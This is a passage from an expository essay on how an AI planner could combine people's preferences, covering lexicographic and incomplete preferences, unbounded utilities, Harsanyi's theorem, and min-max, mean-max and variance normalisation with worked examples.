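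In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that ordered lists of utilities can still represent such preferences without continuity. Nakamura compares two lists at the first place where they differ, and the list with the higher number there is better. For Clara, a one in a million chance of a friend has the list (0.000001, 0), which beats (0, 100), the list for the £100. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends Hausner's result to Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent making a series of decisions. It identifies a simple condition under which a single reward number cannot represent the preferences and the agent needs two.

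Alternatively, the AI can keep one number per outcome but use a larger number system, such as the non-standard reals that Armstrong mentioned. These contain *infinitesimals*, positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. If *ε* is one of them, Clara's utility is the number of friends plus *ε* times the number of pounds. Rizza (2015) proves that, for a class of such orderings with no real-valued utility function, each ordering has uncountably many utility functions that take values in an extended number system.

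Either substitute lets the AI add Clara's utilities to other people's, but her wish for money would almost never count. If the AI adds the lists place by place, the second place matters only when two policies have exactly the same total in the first, which will hardly ever happen when the sum covers billions of people.

The same thing happens within one person's preferences when their first priority concerns a risk. Suppose someone's first priority is not to kill an innocent person. Nearly every act has some chance of killing somebody, so they would have to rank policies by minute differences in that chance and ignore everything else. Some philosophers nevertheless defend ordered utilities as a formal version of the precautionary principle, the idea that we should err on the side of caution when a catastrophe is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Stefánsson's objection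 that the theory is too sensitive to trivial differences in value, and a 2025 reply by Steel, Bartha and DesRoches.

People may also overstate how absolute their preferences are. Many would say they would never risk their life for $10, however small the risk, but they would cross a street to pick up a $10 note they had dropped. Armstrong's first step relies on choices, so it would record a finite trade-off here. *VNM expected utility theory*, a LessWrong post, calls continuity the theory's biggest shortcoming as a standard for how to choose, but adds that the condition isn't very limiting.

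A finite trade-off in someone's choices can also mislead the AI. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky discusses an experiment about Robert, a hospital administrator who can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Most participants were angry with Robert for even considering the question. But the other needs may include a dialysis machine that costs $100,000 and saves three lives. In that case, buying the machine instead of the transplant could save two more lives and leave $900,000 over.

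Yudkowsky concludes that if Robert wants only to save as many lives as possible, he will act as if a life had a consistent price, say $500,000, although he cares nothing for money itself. This price therefore depends on the hospital's budget. If the budget grew, he would accept more expensive ways to save a life, and the price would rise without any change in what he wants. An AI that recorded $500,000 as the value he places on a life would be treating an effect of the budget as a fact about his values.

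### Refusing to compare

In Easwaran's example of incomplete preferences, someone prefers life in the army in some ways and life in the priesthood in others, and can't say which is better overall. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) recall in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves found completeness "very dubious".

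Whether completeness can fail depends on what we mean by a preference. If preferring the army just means that one would choose it, everyone's preferences are complete, so long as they have to choose something. Armstrong's first step therefore seems to avoid the problem, since the AI can always predict what a person would choose if forced to. But a forced choice between options that the person cannot compare may be arbitrary. He might choose the army over the priesthood, then the priesthood over the army with a £1,000 bonus. He obviously prefers the army with the bonus to the army without it, so his choices form a cycle. The AI would then repair a contradiction that it had created by forcing him to choose.

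If the AI accepts the refusal instead, it cannot find a single point of indifference. Mara earlier found the museum as good as a 60% chance of the hike, with the film otherwise. If she were less sure, she might choose the museum when the chance of the hike is below 10% and the gamble when it is above 60%, but be unable to compare them in between. Every number from 0.1 to 0.6 would then be a possible utility for the museum.

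The known substitute represents her by a *set of utility functions*, one for each of these numbers. As with the rational core, she then prefers one lottery to another only when every function ranks the first higher. Each function is one way to complete her preferences without violating the other conditions. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, think a rational person's preferences must allow at least one such completion, even if she never makes it.

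Joel scored the museum 0.8, so its total in Armstrong's sum is now also a range, from 0.9 to 1.4. The hike and the film still total 1 each, so the museum wins if Mara's true number for it is above 0.2 and loses if that number is below 0.2.

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and these can give different answers. A very cautious rule judges each option by its lowest total. The museum's is 0.9, so it loses to both the hike and the film. Another rule takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest totals. With equal weights, the museum gets 1.15 and wins. A more permissive rule, proposed by Isaac Levi, allows any option that comes first under at least one function in the set, which here means all three. The AI cannot determine from Mara's preferences which rule to use.

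McCarthy and his co-authors show that, even without continuity or completeness, transitivity and two-way independence are enough to represent preferences by several ordered lists side by side. One option is then at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on every list. Armstrong's repair guarantees only this kind of representation. Assigning one number to each outcome also requires continuity and completeness, which he dismissed.

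### Utilities without an upper limit

The theorem as stated covers a finite set of outcomes, one of which must be the best. But some people may want more of something without limit, and the set of possible outcomes may be infinite.

The standard illustration is the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ units of utility if this takes *n* tosses. There is a 1/2 chance of winning 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. Even the tiniest chance of playing is then better than any certain prize, so continuity fails just as it did for Clara. The Leningrad game is plainly better than the St Petersburg game because it pays one unit more however the coin lands, but comparing their expected utilities shows no difference because both are infinite.

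Representation theorems usually exclude such games. According to Easwaran, an argument by McGee implies that slightly generalised versions of the theorems' conditions force utilities to have an upper limit if probabilities can be arbitrarily small. Nover and Hájek object that the theory gives no reason for any particular limit.

Easwaran instead compares such games directly. Suppose we add to the St Petersburg game a separate coin toss that wins 3 units on heads and loses 1 on tails. Since heads and tails are equally likely, moving 1.5 units from heads to tails should make no difference. After the move, the toss wins 1.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails, so the game with the toss is better than the game without it. This method ranks many games that expected utility cannot, but it leaves some pairs unranked. It also produces an order instead of a number, so an AI that has to add people's utilities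 together can't use it.

Armstrong limits the problem by how he defines the ends of the scale. The top of a person's scale is the best that the AI could do for them, not the best that could happen in the universe. For someone who wants as many paperclips as possible, there may be no best universe, but there may well be a greatest number of paperclips that an AI could make. If that number is 10³⁰, making them all scores 1 and each paperclip adds 10⁻³⁰. Unlike the limits that Nover and Hájek criticise, this one has a source, the AI's power.

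The paperclip example comes from a commenter on *CEV-inspired models*, who doubted that this would be enough if the universe had no limit. The AI would then assign 1 to devoting itself entirely to paperclips and 0 to individual paperclips. The reply was "Yep", and a later prediction in the discussion was that a certain proportion of the universe would probably become paperclips.

That prediction makes sense if the AI's resources are finite, however large. If they are infinite, ten paperclips and ten trillion both score 0, and turning a tenth of the universe into paperclips produces infinitely many, the same as turning all of it. The AI can then no longer determine how much to give this person from the number of paperclips alone.

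A finite universe can cause the same problem if the AI does not know its size, because Armstrong's scale uses expected utility. If the AI assigns a probability of 1/2ⁿ to being able to make 2ⁿ paperclips, for every *n* ≥ 1, the expected number is infinite, as in the St Petersburg game. The person's scale then has no top, even though the AI is certain that it will run out of material.

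## Min-max normalisation and the sum of utilities

Even when everyone has a utility function, the AI cannot just add the utilities, because their units are arbitrary. Ana's utilities for the policies P, Q, R and S were 10, 2, 0 and 0, and Ben's were 3, 10, 9 and 0. Adding them gives 13 for P and 12 for Q, so P wins. If Ben's scale ran from 0 to 20 instead, Q would win by 22 to 16.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

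The AI cannot learn which scale is right from Ana's and Ben's choices. Ben's choices show how he ranks gambles over his own prospects, but not whether Q would do more for him than P would do for Ana, because nobody has to choose between being Ben with Q and being Ana with P. For this reason, the economist Lionel Robbins wanted in the 1930s to limit economists to questions of Pareto-optimality. In this example they could reject R and S, since Ana and Ben both prefer Q to either, but choosing between P and Q would be a political matter.

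Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes what other economists have done instead. Some assume that comparisons are possible and work out which rules follow, without explaining how anyone would make them. Some use money in place of utility, as in consumer surplus, which Peitler and Schlag (2023) call the standard tool for evaluating consumers' joint welfare in markets. This favours the rich, who can bid more for the same benefit because each pound usually matters less to them. Others replace utility with goods such as health and freedom, but then somebody has to decide how much each good counts for people with very different aims. Others use only people's separate preferences and look for a fair procedure. Armstrong's rule takes this last approach.

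Pivato thinks crude comparisons are possible. If Zara's family is healthy and safe while Juan's is dying of haemorrhagic fever, few would deny that Zara is better off. He also points out that people regularly choose between future selves. Someone deciding whether to have therapy or take an addictive drug is comparing the lives of people with somewhat different personalities. If we can do that, we can probably compare some lives that are not our own. Such judgements may be enough to decide whether to pay for disaster relief, but probably not to settle a close contest between P and Q.

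In the discussion of *CEV-inspired models*, a reader asked how CEV could add different people's utilities if economists consider it impossible to compare them. Armstrong replied that there are many ways to compare utilities, but that no method can have most of the properties one would want.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give a precise version. It assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the conditions of expected utility theory, and that the preferences of a planner who chooses for the group, here the AI, satisfy them too. It also assumes a Pareto condition. If everyone finds lottery *p* at least as good as *q*, the planner must agree, and if someone also strictly prefers *p*, the planner must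 strictly prefer it. The planner's utility function then has to be

*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ + *c*,

where *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the people's utility functions, the weights *w* are all positive, and the constant *c* has no effect on the ranking. This version of the theorem requires that each person care about some pair of lotteries between which everybody else is indifferent.

If everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, the planner must be too, so the planner's utility *U* can depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two lotteries gives each person the average of their two expected utilities, and it must also give the planner the average of the two values of *U*. Only a weighted sum plus a constant preserves averages. A planner who considered only the worse-off person would violate the theorem's assumptions. If one outcome gives Ana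 1 and Ben 0 and another does the reverse, each outcome scores 0, but a coin toss between them gives both people an expected utility of 0.5 and so scores 0.5 instead of the average, 0. Some would say the toss is fairer, but a planner who agrees has to give up independence.

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open. If Ana's weight is 1 and Ben's is *w*, P scores 10 + 3*w* and Q scores 2 + 10*w*. P wins if *w* is below 8/7, or about 1.14, and Q wins if it is above. So, like Robbins's argument, the theorem doesn't determine whether P or Q is better. The weights can even depend on people's preferences. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) points out that a planner could give someone almost no weight for having bad taste, or extra weight for having unusual preferences that need protection.

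Amartya Sen and later John Weymark also disputed that the theorem supports utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total well-being. If we square the expected utility of every lottery in Ben's example, the lotteries stay in the same order, so his preferences don't show which set of numbers measures how well off he is. If the squares do, the planner is not maximising total well-being. This objection matters less for Armstrong's model, which combines what people want, but one should not read the model's total as an amount of happiness.

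### Whose beliefs the AI uses

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that people agree on the probabilities. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers people who disagree. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The robot's camera will show the cake with a red or green tint. Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. They know each other's opinions, and neither is persuaded.

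If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees a red tint and to Bob when it sees a green one, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the bet, but a robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed equal weights will halve it whatever the tint, because halving scores 40 and giving it all to one person scores 30. Critch proves that any other fixed weights also leave at least one of them worse off, by their own estimate, than the bet would.

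To be Pareto-optimal by Alice's and Bob's own estimates, the robot must multiply each person's weight by the probability they gave to what it then saw. If the weights start equal and the robot sees red, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's becomes 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while halving it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20. Over time, influence shifts to whoever better predicts what the robot observes. If everyone has the same beliefs, the weights stay constant and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

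Armstrong's post does not specify whose probabilities determine a person's expected utility. If the AI uses each person's own probabilities, it faces Critch's problem, in which people who are wrong about the facts gradually lose influence over everything else. It will also give Yudkowsky's Fred the empty box.

The AI could use its own probabilities instead, which fits better with asking what people would want if they knew more. Everyone's expected utilities then rest on the same beliefs, so the weights can stay fixed. Alice and Bob miss a bet they both wanted, but they can't both be right about the odds. If red and green are in fact equally likely, the bet is worth 15 to each of them. Whatever the true chance of red, their expected utilities from the bet add up to 30, so it cannot give both of them the 20 they would get from halving the cake.

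Critch's result matters more if people have to agree before anyone builds the AI, because they will judge the agreement by what they believe at the time. He has in mind cases such as two nations deciding whether to share an AI or race each other. The rest of this section assumes that the AI uses its own probabilities.

### The min-max rule

Armstrong's normalisation fixes the weights. For each person *i* and policy *π*, it replaces the expected utility *u*ᵢ(*π*) with

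*v*ᵢ(*π*) = (*u*ᵢ(*π*) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where maxᵢ and minᵢ are the highest and lowest expected utilities that any of the AI's policies would give that person.

The original scale no longer matters. Adding a constant to all of Ben's utilities changes nothing, because the subtractions remove it. Multiplying them all by 2 doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the result stays the same. In Harsanyi's terms, each person's weight is 1 divided by the range of their utilities. The formula is undefined for someone who is indifferent between all policies, but the AI can leave that person out of the sum.

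| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 |

Moving from P to Q would cost Ana 0.8 and gain Ben only 0.7, so the AI chooses P.

### How an unwanted option changes the result

Now suppose that S, which nobody wanted, is impossible. Ana's scores stay the same, because she finds R just as bad as S. But Ben's worst option is now P, so his utilities run from 3 to 10 instead of 0 to 10.

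| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Sum | 1 | 1.2 | 0.86 |

Moving from P to Q now raises Ben's normalised utility by 1.0 and still lowers Ana's by 0.8, so Q has the higher sum. This violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires that the ranking of two options not depend on which other options exist. This condition is different from the independence condition for mixtures of lotteries. An AI that couldn't carry out S would choose Q. If it became able to carry out S, it would switch to P, even though it would never choose S and nobody had changed their mind.

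Kenneth Arrow's original condition keeps the options fixed and varies people's opinions. Min-max violates this version too. If S remains possible but Ben comes to think it as good as P, his scores for P, Q and R become the ones in the second table, and Q wins. A change in his opinion of S has reversed the ranking of P and Q.

A commenter on Armstrong's post gave another example, in which Alice and Bob both like cookies but Bob also hates being whipped. Under min-max, Alice gets more cookies than Bob, and how many more depends on how much Bob hates being whipped, even though nobody whips him.

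Suppose Alice and Bob are to share 100 cookies, and *n* cookies give either of them a utility of √*n*, so each extra cookie matters less. If whips did not exist, each person's utility would range from 0 to 10 and the AI would give them 50 cookies each. Now add a whip that Alice doesn't mind but that would lower Bob's utility by 10. His range doubles, so any gain to him counts half as much, and the sum of normalised utilities is highest when Alice gets 80 cookies and Bob gets 20. If the whip were twice as painful, Alice would get 90 and Bob 10.

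One reply was that what might have happened can properly affect what we ought to do, so the example does not prove that anything is wrong. The answer was that this case still feels wrong. It seems especially unfair that Bob loses cookies because he has more to fear.

Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, however. The best-known theoretical defence of the min-max rule is *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999). Its abstract opens with a quotation explaining that we can learn whether A prefers *x* to *y* more strongly than B prefers *y* to *x* only by considering how both people compare *x* and *y* with other options. If P and Q were the only policies, the AI would know that Ana prefers one and Ben the other, but not how strongly. To find out, it would have to ask how they compare P and Q with another option, such as S.

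Arrow's impossibility theorem gives a further reason. If there are at least three options, a rule that ranks them for every combination of individual preferences cannot satisfy both the Pareto condition and independence of irrelevant alternatives unless one person dictates the result. Börgers and Choo note that, as Sen showed in 1970, the theorem still holds when people have expected utilities over lotteries. Another formula based on the same information would therefore not avoid the problem, though Armstrong can still ask which other options should affect the scale.

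### Normalising over Pareto-optimal options only

Armstrong responded to the whipping example by suggesting that the AI could discard all options that are not Pareto-optimal before it normalises. He thought this less elegant mathematically, but it would prevent things that nobody wants from affecting the result. It works well in the cookie example because Alice gains nothing when Bob is whipped, so no Pareto-optimal plan includes a whipping, and each person gets 50 cookies.

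It works less well for Ana and Ben. They both prefer Q to R and S, so only P and Q remain. Ana scores P as 1 and Q as 0, while Ben does the reverse, so the two policies tie with a total of 1 each. They would still tie if Ben only slightly preferred Q, with utilities of 9.9 for P and 10 for Q before normalisation.

When two people have different favourites, the favourites always tie. If one Pareto-optimal policy is better for Ana than another, it must be worse for Ben, because otherwise the other policy would not be Pareto-optimal. Each person's favourite is therefore the other's worst remaining policy, and scores 1 + 0. A compromise can still win, as the museum did for Mara and Joel.

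This tie can disappear when there are more people. But if only two Pareto-optimal policies remain, everyone who has a preference gives one of them 1 and the other 0. Adding the scores then amounts to a majority vote, in which a weak preference counts as much as a strong one.

Rejected options can still affect the result. Suppose the AI discovers a policy T that gives Ana a utility of 11 and Ben a utility of 0. T is Pareto-optimal because no other policy is better for Ana.

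| | P | Q | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.89 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.19 | 1 | 1 |

P now wins, although it tied with Q before. If the new policy had instead been worth 0 to Ana and 11 to Ben, Q would have won. In both cases the AI rejects the new policy, but discovering it breaks the tie.

Armstrong's fix removes only options that nobody likes, and in a population of billions there may be few such options. If one person would enjoy seeing Bob whipped more than anything else the AI could do, whipping Bob is Pareto-optimal again, and Bob's fear again reduces his share of the cookies.

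### Axioms for the rule

Dhillon and Mertens call the min-max sum *relative utilitarianism*. They weaken Arrow's conditions and prove that only this rule satisfies the weakened set. Their main change is to independence of irrelevant alternatives, which no longer requires society to ignore how strongly people prefer things.

They instead require society to ignore only *redundant* options. An option is redundant if there is a lottery over the other options that everybody finds exactly as good. A coin toss between P and R is redundant, but S is not, because Ben finds S worse than every mixture of P, Q and R. The condition therefore lets S affect the ranking of P and Q.

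They also require *anonymity*, meaning that exchanging two people's preferences must not affect the result. *Monotonicity* conditions require, roughly, that an option not fall in society's ranking because somebody has come to like it more, and theirs is a very weak one. *Continuity* means that a small change in individual preferences should not produce a sudden change in society's preferences. Without it, one person's weight could depend on how many others have the same preferences. Dhillon and Mertens need an intricate definition of continuity because Graciela Chichilnisky proved in 1985 that no anonymous rule that respects unanimity can be continuous in a simpler sense.

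Börgers and Choo derive the same rule from slightly different conditions, and their proof shows more clearly what each condition does. They begin with the Pareto condition, which by Harsanyi's theorem gives a weighted sum of the 0–1 utilities. To find how a planner weighs two people, they look for a pair of lotteries between which the planner and everybody else are indifferent, but on which these two people disagree. If Ana gains 0.2 on the 0–1 scale and Ben loses 0.1, the planner must give Ben twice Ana's weight.

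Their next condition, *separability*, requires that the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's depend only on what those two people want, so nobody can get extra weight for being in a minority. If there is a third person, Cara, and only Ben's preferences change, the ratio of Ana's weight to Cara's stays the same. Ben's weight must therefore change by the same factor relative to Ana's as it does relative to Cara's. The factor relative to Ana's weight cannot depend on what Cara wants, and the factor relative to Cara's cannot depend on what Ana wants. Since the two factors are equal, they depend only on Ben's preferences. Each person's weight is therefore a function of their own preferences alone. The proof needs at least three people because of this argument.

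*Invariance* is their version of the condition on redundant options. Suppose Ana ranks Q between P and S, and everybody else is indifferent among the three. Q is then redundant, since everyone finds it as good as some gamble between P and S. If Ana changes only which gamble she finds as good as Q, her weight must stay the same.

Separability has already made Ana's weight independent of other people's preferences, so if the change does not affect her weight when the others are indifferent, it does not affect it whatever they want. We can turn her preferences into any others that the proof allows by changing her opinion of one option at a time. Her weight therefore cannot depend on what she wants, and the planner may not give her less weight for bad taste. Anonymity then makes everybody's weight equal, which gives the min-max rule.

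The proof assumes that no two people have identical preferences and that there are more than six times as many options as people. An AI with great power would have plenty of options, but it is less obvious that it should accept the conditions. Börgers and Choo say they are describing what a planner's choices would reveal, and they don't argue that a planner ought to choose this way. I find invariance the most doubtful condition. Dhillon and Mertens defend their version by arguing that only the combinations of expected utilities that people can attain should matter. But invariance is the condition that prevents a person's opinions about middling options from affecting their weight, so the weight depends only on their best and worst options. Other scales take the middling options into account.

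In 1998 Dhillon published an earlier, incorrect proof of this kind, based on her extended Pareto axiom. The axiom requires that combining a subgroup's preferences first, and then treating the subgroup as one person, give the same result as combining everybody's preferences at once. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)*, refuted part of the main theorem, and Karni and Weymark consider it an open question whether her axioms lead to the rule. The counterexample does not affect the 1999 theorem, but Börgers and Choo also found that the 1999 paper wrongly claims that monotonicity implies separability. An example two pages later in that paper contradicts the claim.

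### Equal ranges and equal treatment

Karni and Weymark give a more direct argument for equal weights. Suppose Ana prefers *p* to *q*, Ben prefers *q* to *p* equally strongly, and nobody else cares. They hold that an impartial observer should be indifferent between *p* and *q*. Together with Harsanyi's conditions, this requirement makes all weights equal, because otherwise Ana's gain and Ben's loss would not cancel out.

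This argument depends on its measure of strength of preference. Karni and Weymark measure how strongly Ana prefers *p* by how much it increases her chance of getting her best outcome instead of her worst. They assume that an increase of ten percentage points is worth the same to her as to Ben. They call this a normative judgement and don't claim that their measure is the only one possible. Their measure treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, whether or not they do. Robbins, who doubted that science could compare people's satisfaction, likewise thought that assuming equal capacities rested on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration".

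Whether the assumption is fair depends partly on what the AI can do. Suppose Gus and Hana want to watch different films. Gus hardly cares, but Hana has looked forward to hers for years. If the AI could only choose a film, each person's favourite would score 1 and the other film 0, so the films would tie, which is unfair to Hana.

A powerful AI can also make both Gus and Hana much better or worse off than the choice of film could. Suppose we could measure everyone's feelings on a common scale. The film matters 1 unit to Gus and 10 to Hana, and for each of them the best and worst the AI could do are 1,000 units apart. Min-max then values the choice of film at 0.001 for Gus and 0.01 for Hana, so her preference gets ten times as much weight as his. A wide range of options can therefore make min-max better at distinguishing people who care about something from people who do not.

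But suppose Hana feels everything ten times as intensely as Gus. For her, the best and worst are 10,000 units apart, the film is worth 10 / 10,000 = 0.001, and the films tie again. The rule treats Hana's intensity as if it were a larger unit of measurement, and it can't do otherwise, because she and a calmer person with the same priorities would choose the same gambles.

Ignoring overall intensity can be defended, because if the AI counted it, a person who felt everything a million times as strongly as others could outweigh a city. People accept something similar in elections, where each voter has one vote however much they care. Min-max differs from voting, however, in that a person's influence on an ordinary choice depends on what else they are afraid of.

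Suppose the AI from the earlier example could also torture both Ana and Ben. Ana is indifferent between S and a gamble with a 10% chance of torture and a 90% chance of P, so her utility for torture is −90. Ben fears torture more and is indifferent between S and a gamble with a 5% chance of torture and a 95% chance of Q, so his is −190. Ana's range is now 100 and Ben's is 200. Moving from P to Q lowers her normalised utility by 8/100 = 0.08 and raises his by 7/200 = 0.035, so P has the higher sum. If their fears were swapped, the move would lower hers by 0.04 and raise his by 0.07, and Q would have the higher sum. In both cases everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, but the person who fears torture more has less influence on choices that have nothing to do with torture.

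## Other ways of normalising utilities

Armstrong worked for several years with the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt and the philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill to find a better scale than min-max. The search began at the Future of Humanity Institute. In *Gains from trade* (2013), he reported that they had learned a lot about how hard the problem was but had made very little progress in solving it.

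They wanted a rule that would also help a single person who cannot decide between moral theories. Someone might be 99% sure that only the average utility in a population matters and 1% sure that the total matters. A thousand people with a utility of 1 each then score 1 on the first theory and 1,000 on the second. If this person weights each score by its probability and adds the results, the second theory will determine most of their decisions, despite their 1% confidence in it. The mathematics is the same as for a group, with theories in place of people and degrees of confidence in place of equal votes.

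In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018), Armstrong wrote that "in a certain sense, this work failed". No normalisation rule was clearly better than the others in every way, and min-max, which he considered the dumbest, did best on formal tests.

### Scales based on a random policy

If the AI drew one of its policies at random, Ana's utility would be a random number with an average and a spread, and either could fix her unit. This requires a probability for each policy. The simplest choice is to count all policies as equally likely, which Armstrong does when nothing better is available.

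*Mean-max normalisation* sets the distance from a person's average policy to their best one to 1:

*v*ᵢ(*π*) = (*u*ᵢ(*π*) − meanᵢ) / (maxᵢ − meanᵢ).

Armstrong liked mean-max best. An agent working only for Ana would try to move the world from a random outcome to her favourite, and mean-max gives that full improvement the same value for everyone. He could not see why the worst outcome should matter in the same way, and he worried that a scale starting there might invite extortion. For the same reason, he saw little point in *mean-min*, which measures from the worst policy to the average.

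*Variance normalisation* divides by the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean:

*v*ᵢ(*π*) = (*u*ᵢ(*π*) − meanᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ, where *σ*ᵢ² is the average of (*u*ᵢ(*π*) − meanᵢ)² over all policies.

Subtracting the mean from a utility and dividing by the standard deviation gives a z-score, which statisticians use to compare quantities that have no common unit. Every policy affects the standard deviation, whereas min-max normalisation depends only on the best and worst policies.

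*Mean-difference normalisation* divides by the average gap between two policies drawn at random:

*v*ᵢ(*π*) = *u*ᵢ(*π*) / *d*ᵢ, where *d*ᵢ is the average of |*u*ᵢ(*π*) − *u*ᵢ(*ρ*)| over all pairs of policies *π* and *ρ*.

This also measures spread, but without squaring, so a gap twice as large counts twice as much.

Ana's utilities for P, Q, R and S are 10, 2, 0 and 0, with a mean of 3. Ben's are 3, 10, 9 and 0, with a mean of 5.5. Moving from P to Q lowers Ana's utility by 8 of her units and raises Ben's by 7 of his. Each rule divides these numbers by a different amount.

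| Rule | Ana divides by | Ben divides by | Ana's loss | Ben's gain | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 10 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | P |
| Mean-max | 7 | 4.5 | 1.14 | 1.56 | Q |
| Variance | 4.12 | 4.15 | 1.94 | 1.69 | P |
| Mean difference | 4 | 4.5 | 2.00 | 1.56 | P |

Mean-max picks Q because Ben likes two of the four policies. A random policy already gets him more than half of the way to his favourite, so the remaining gap is small, and normalising by that gap gives his utilities more weight.

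### Three tests

None of these rules satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, and all of them sometimes let people gain by misreporting what they want. A small change in people's utilities changes the totals only slightly under each rule, though it can still change which option wins when the totals are close. Armstrong used three other tests to distinguish the rules.

The first concerns duplicates. If the AI can carry out S in seven ways that nobody can tell apart, the choice between P and Q should stay the same. But the six extra copies of S lower both means, to 1.2 for Ana and 2.2 for Ben. Under mean-max, her loss is then 8/8.8 = 0.91 and his gain is 7/7.8 = 0.90, so the AI switches from Q to P.

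A single copy of P is even more disruptive.

| Rule | Ana's loss | Ben's gain | Winner with P once | Winner with P twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.80 | 0.70 | P | P |
| Mean-max | 1.43 | 1.40 | Q | P |
| Variance | 1.73 | 1.82 | P | Q |
| Mean difference | 1.67 | 1.68 | P | Q |

The copy raises Ana's average utility, bringing it closer to her maximum, so she gets more weight under mean-max. It also puts a larger share of the policies at the top of her scale and a smaller share at the bottom. This widens the spread of her utilities, so she gets less weight under variance and mean difference. Adding the copy would make those two rules reject P, which they would otherwise choose.

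The second test concerns facts that nobody cares about. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI will face a yes-or-no question that matters only to Ana, and otherwise it will face one that matters only to Ben. The right answer to Ana's question is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0, so her expected utility for a policy is either 0.5 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Now suppose that, if the AI gets Ana's question, it will also see whether a distant star looks slightly redder or slightly bluer. Some policies will now answer correctly for only one of the colours, which gives her 0.25. Including these policies lowers her standard deviation to 0.18 while Ben's stays the same, so she gets about 41% more weight relative to him. Under mean difference, she gets a third more. The extra weight doesn't affect which policy is best here, because Ana and Ben never disagree, but it would matter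 if they did.

The minimum, mean and maximum do not have this problem. The AI can do its best for each colour separately, so the overall maximum is the probability-weighted average of the maximums for each colour, and the same is true of the mean and minimum. Spreads do not combine this way, because independent choices partly cancel out. Armstrong thought the failure of spreads to do so was a serious worry, since there is no end to such details, including his examples of the colour of the ink in a proposal and the height of the next animal we see.

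The third test is whether someone who wanted exactly the opposite of what Ana wants would get the same scale. Mean-max fails this test. Ana's best policy is 7 above her average and her worst is 3 below it, so mean-max would divide her utilities by 7 and her opposite's by 3, giving her opposite more than twice her weight.

| Rule | Ignores duplicates | Ignores irrelevant facts | Treats opposites alike |
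|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean-max | No | Yes | No |
| Mean-min | No | Yes | No |
| Variance | No | No | Yes |
| Mean difference | No | No | Yes |

Min-max passes all three tests because it uses only the two ends of the scale. A duplicate creates no new best or worst, irrelevant facts leave both unchanged, and reversing a person's wishes only swaps them. Using only the two ends is also what makes min-max depend on torture. The tests omit some desirable properties. For example, a reader of Armstrong's post suggested that a good rule should be easy to estimate from a sample of policies. Variance does well on this and min-max does badly, because a sample will rarely contain the very worst thing an AI could do to somebody.

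One could also repair the other rules by making identical policies share the probability of a single policy. That would deal with the seven versions of S, but it would not help if one person in a billion slightly preferred the third version to the fourth, because those two would then no longer be identical.

### The argument for variance

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), Armstrong's three collaborators, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, reach a different conclusion from his and tentatively recommend normalising by variance. They judge rules by a *principle of equal say*, under which theories that someone finds equally likely should have equal influence on what that person does. They write mainly about theories but expect the arguments to apply to people too.

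Their objection to mean-max resembles Armstrong's third test. Suppose Dora rates nine of ten policies excellent (10) and one terrible (0), while Emil rates one excellent and nine terrible. Mean-max divides each person's utilities by the gap between their maximum and their average, which is 1 for Dora and 9 for Emil. Each unit of Dora's original utility therefore counts nine times as much as one of Emil's. It is hard to see why disliking only one policy should give Dora that much more influence than Emil, who likes only one.

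They argue against min-max with the example of Sophie, who is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory that forbids lying absolutely. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family with a lie. Min-max puts the worst outcome of each theory at 0, so a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, and would have to even if she gave the second theory only a 0.000001% chance.

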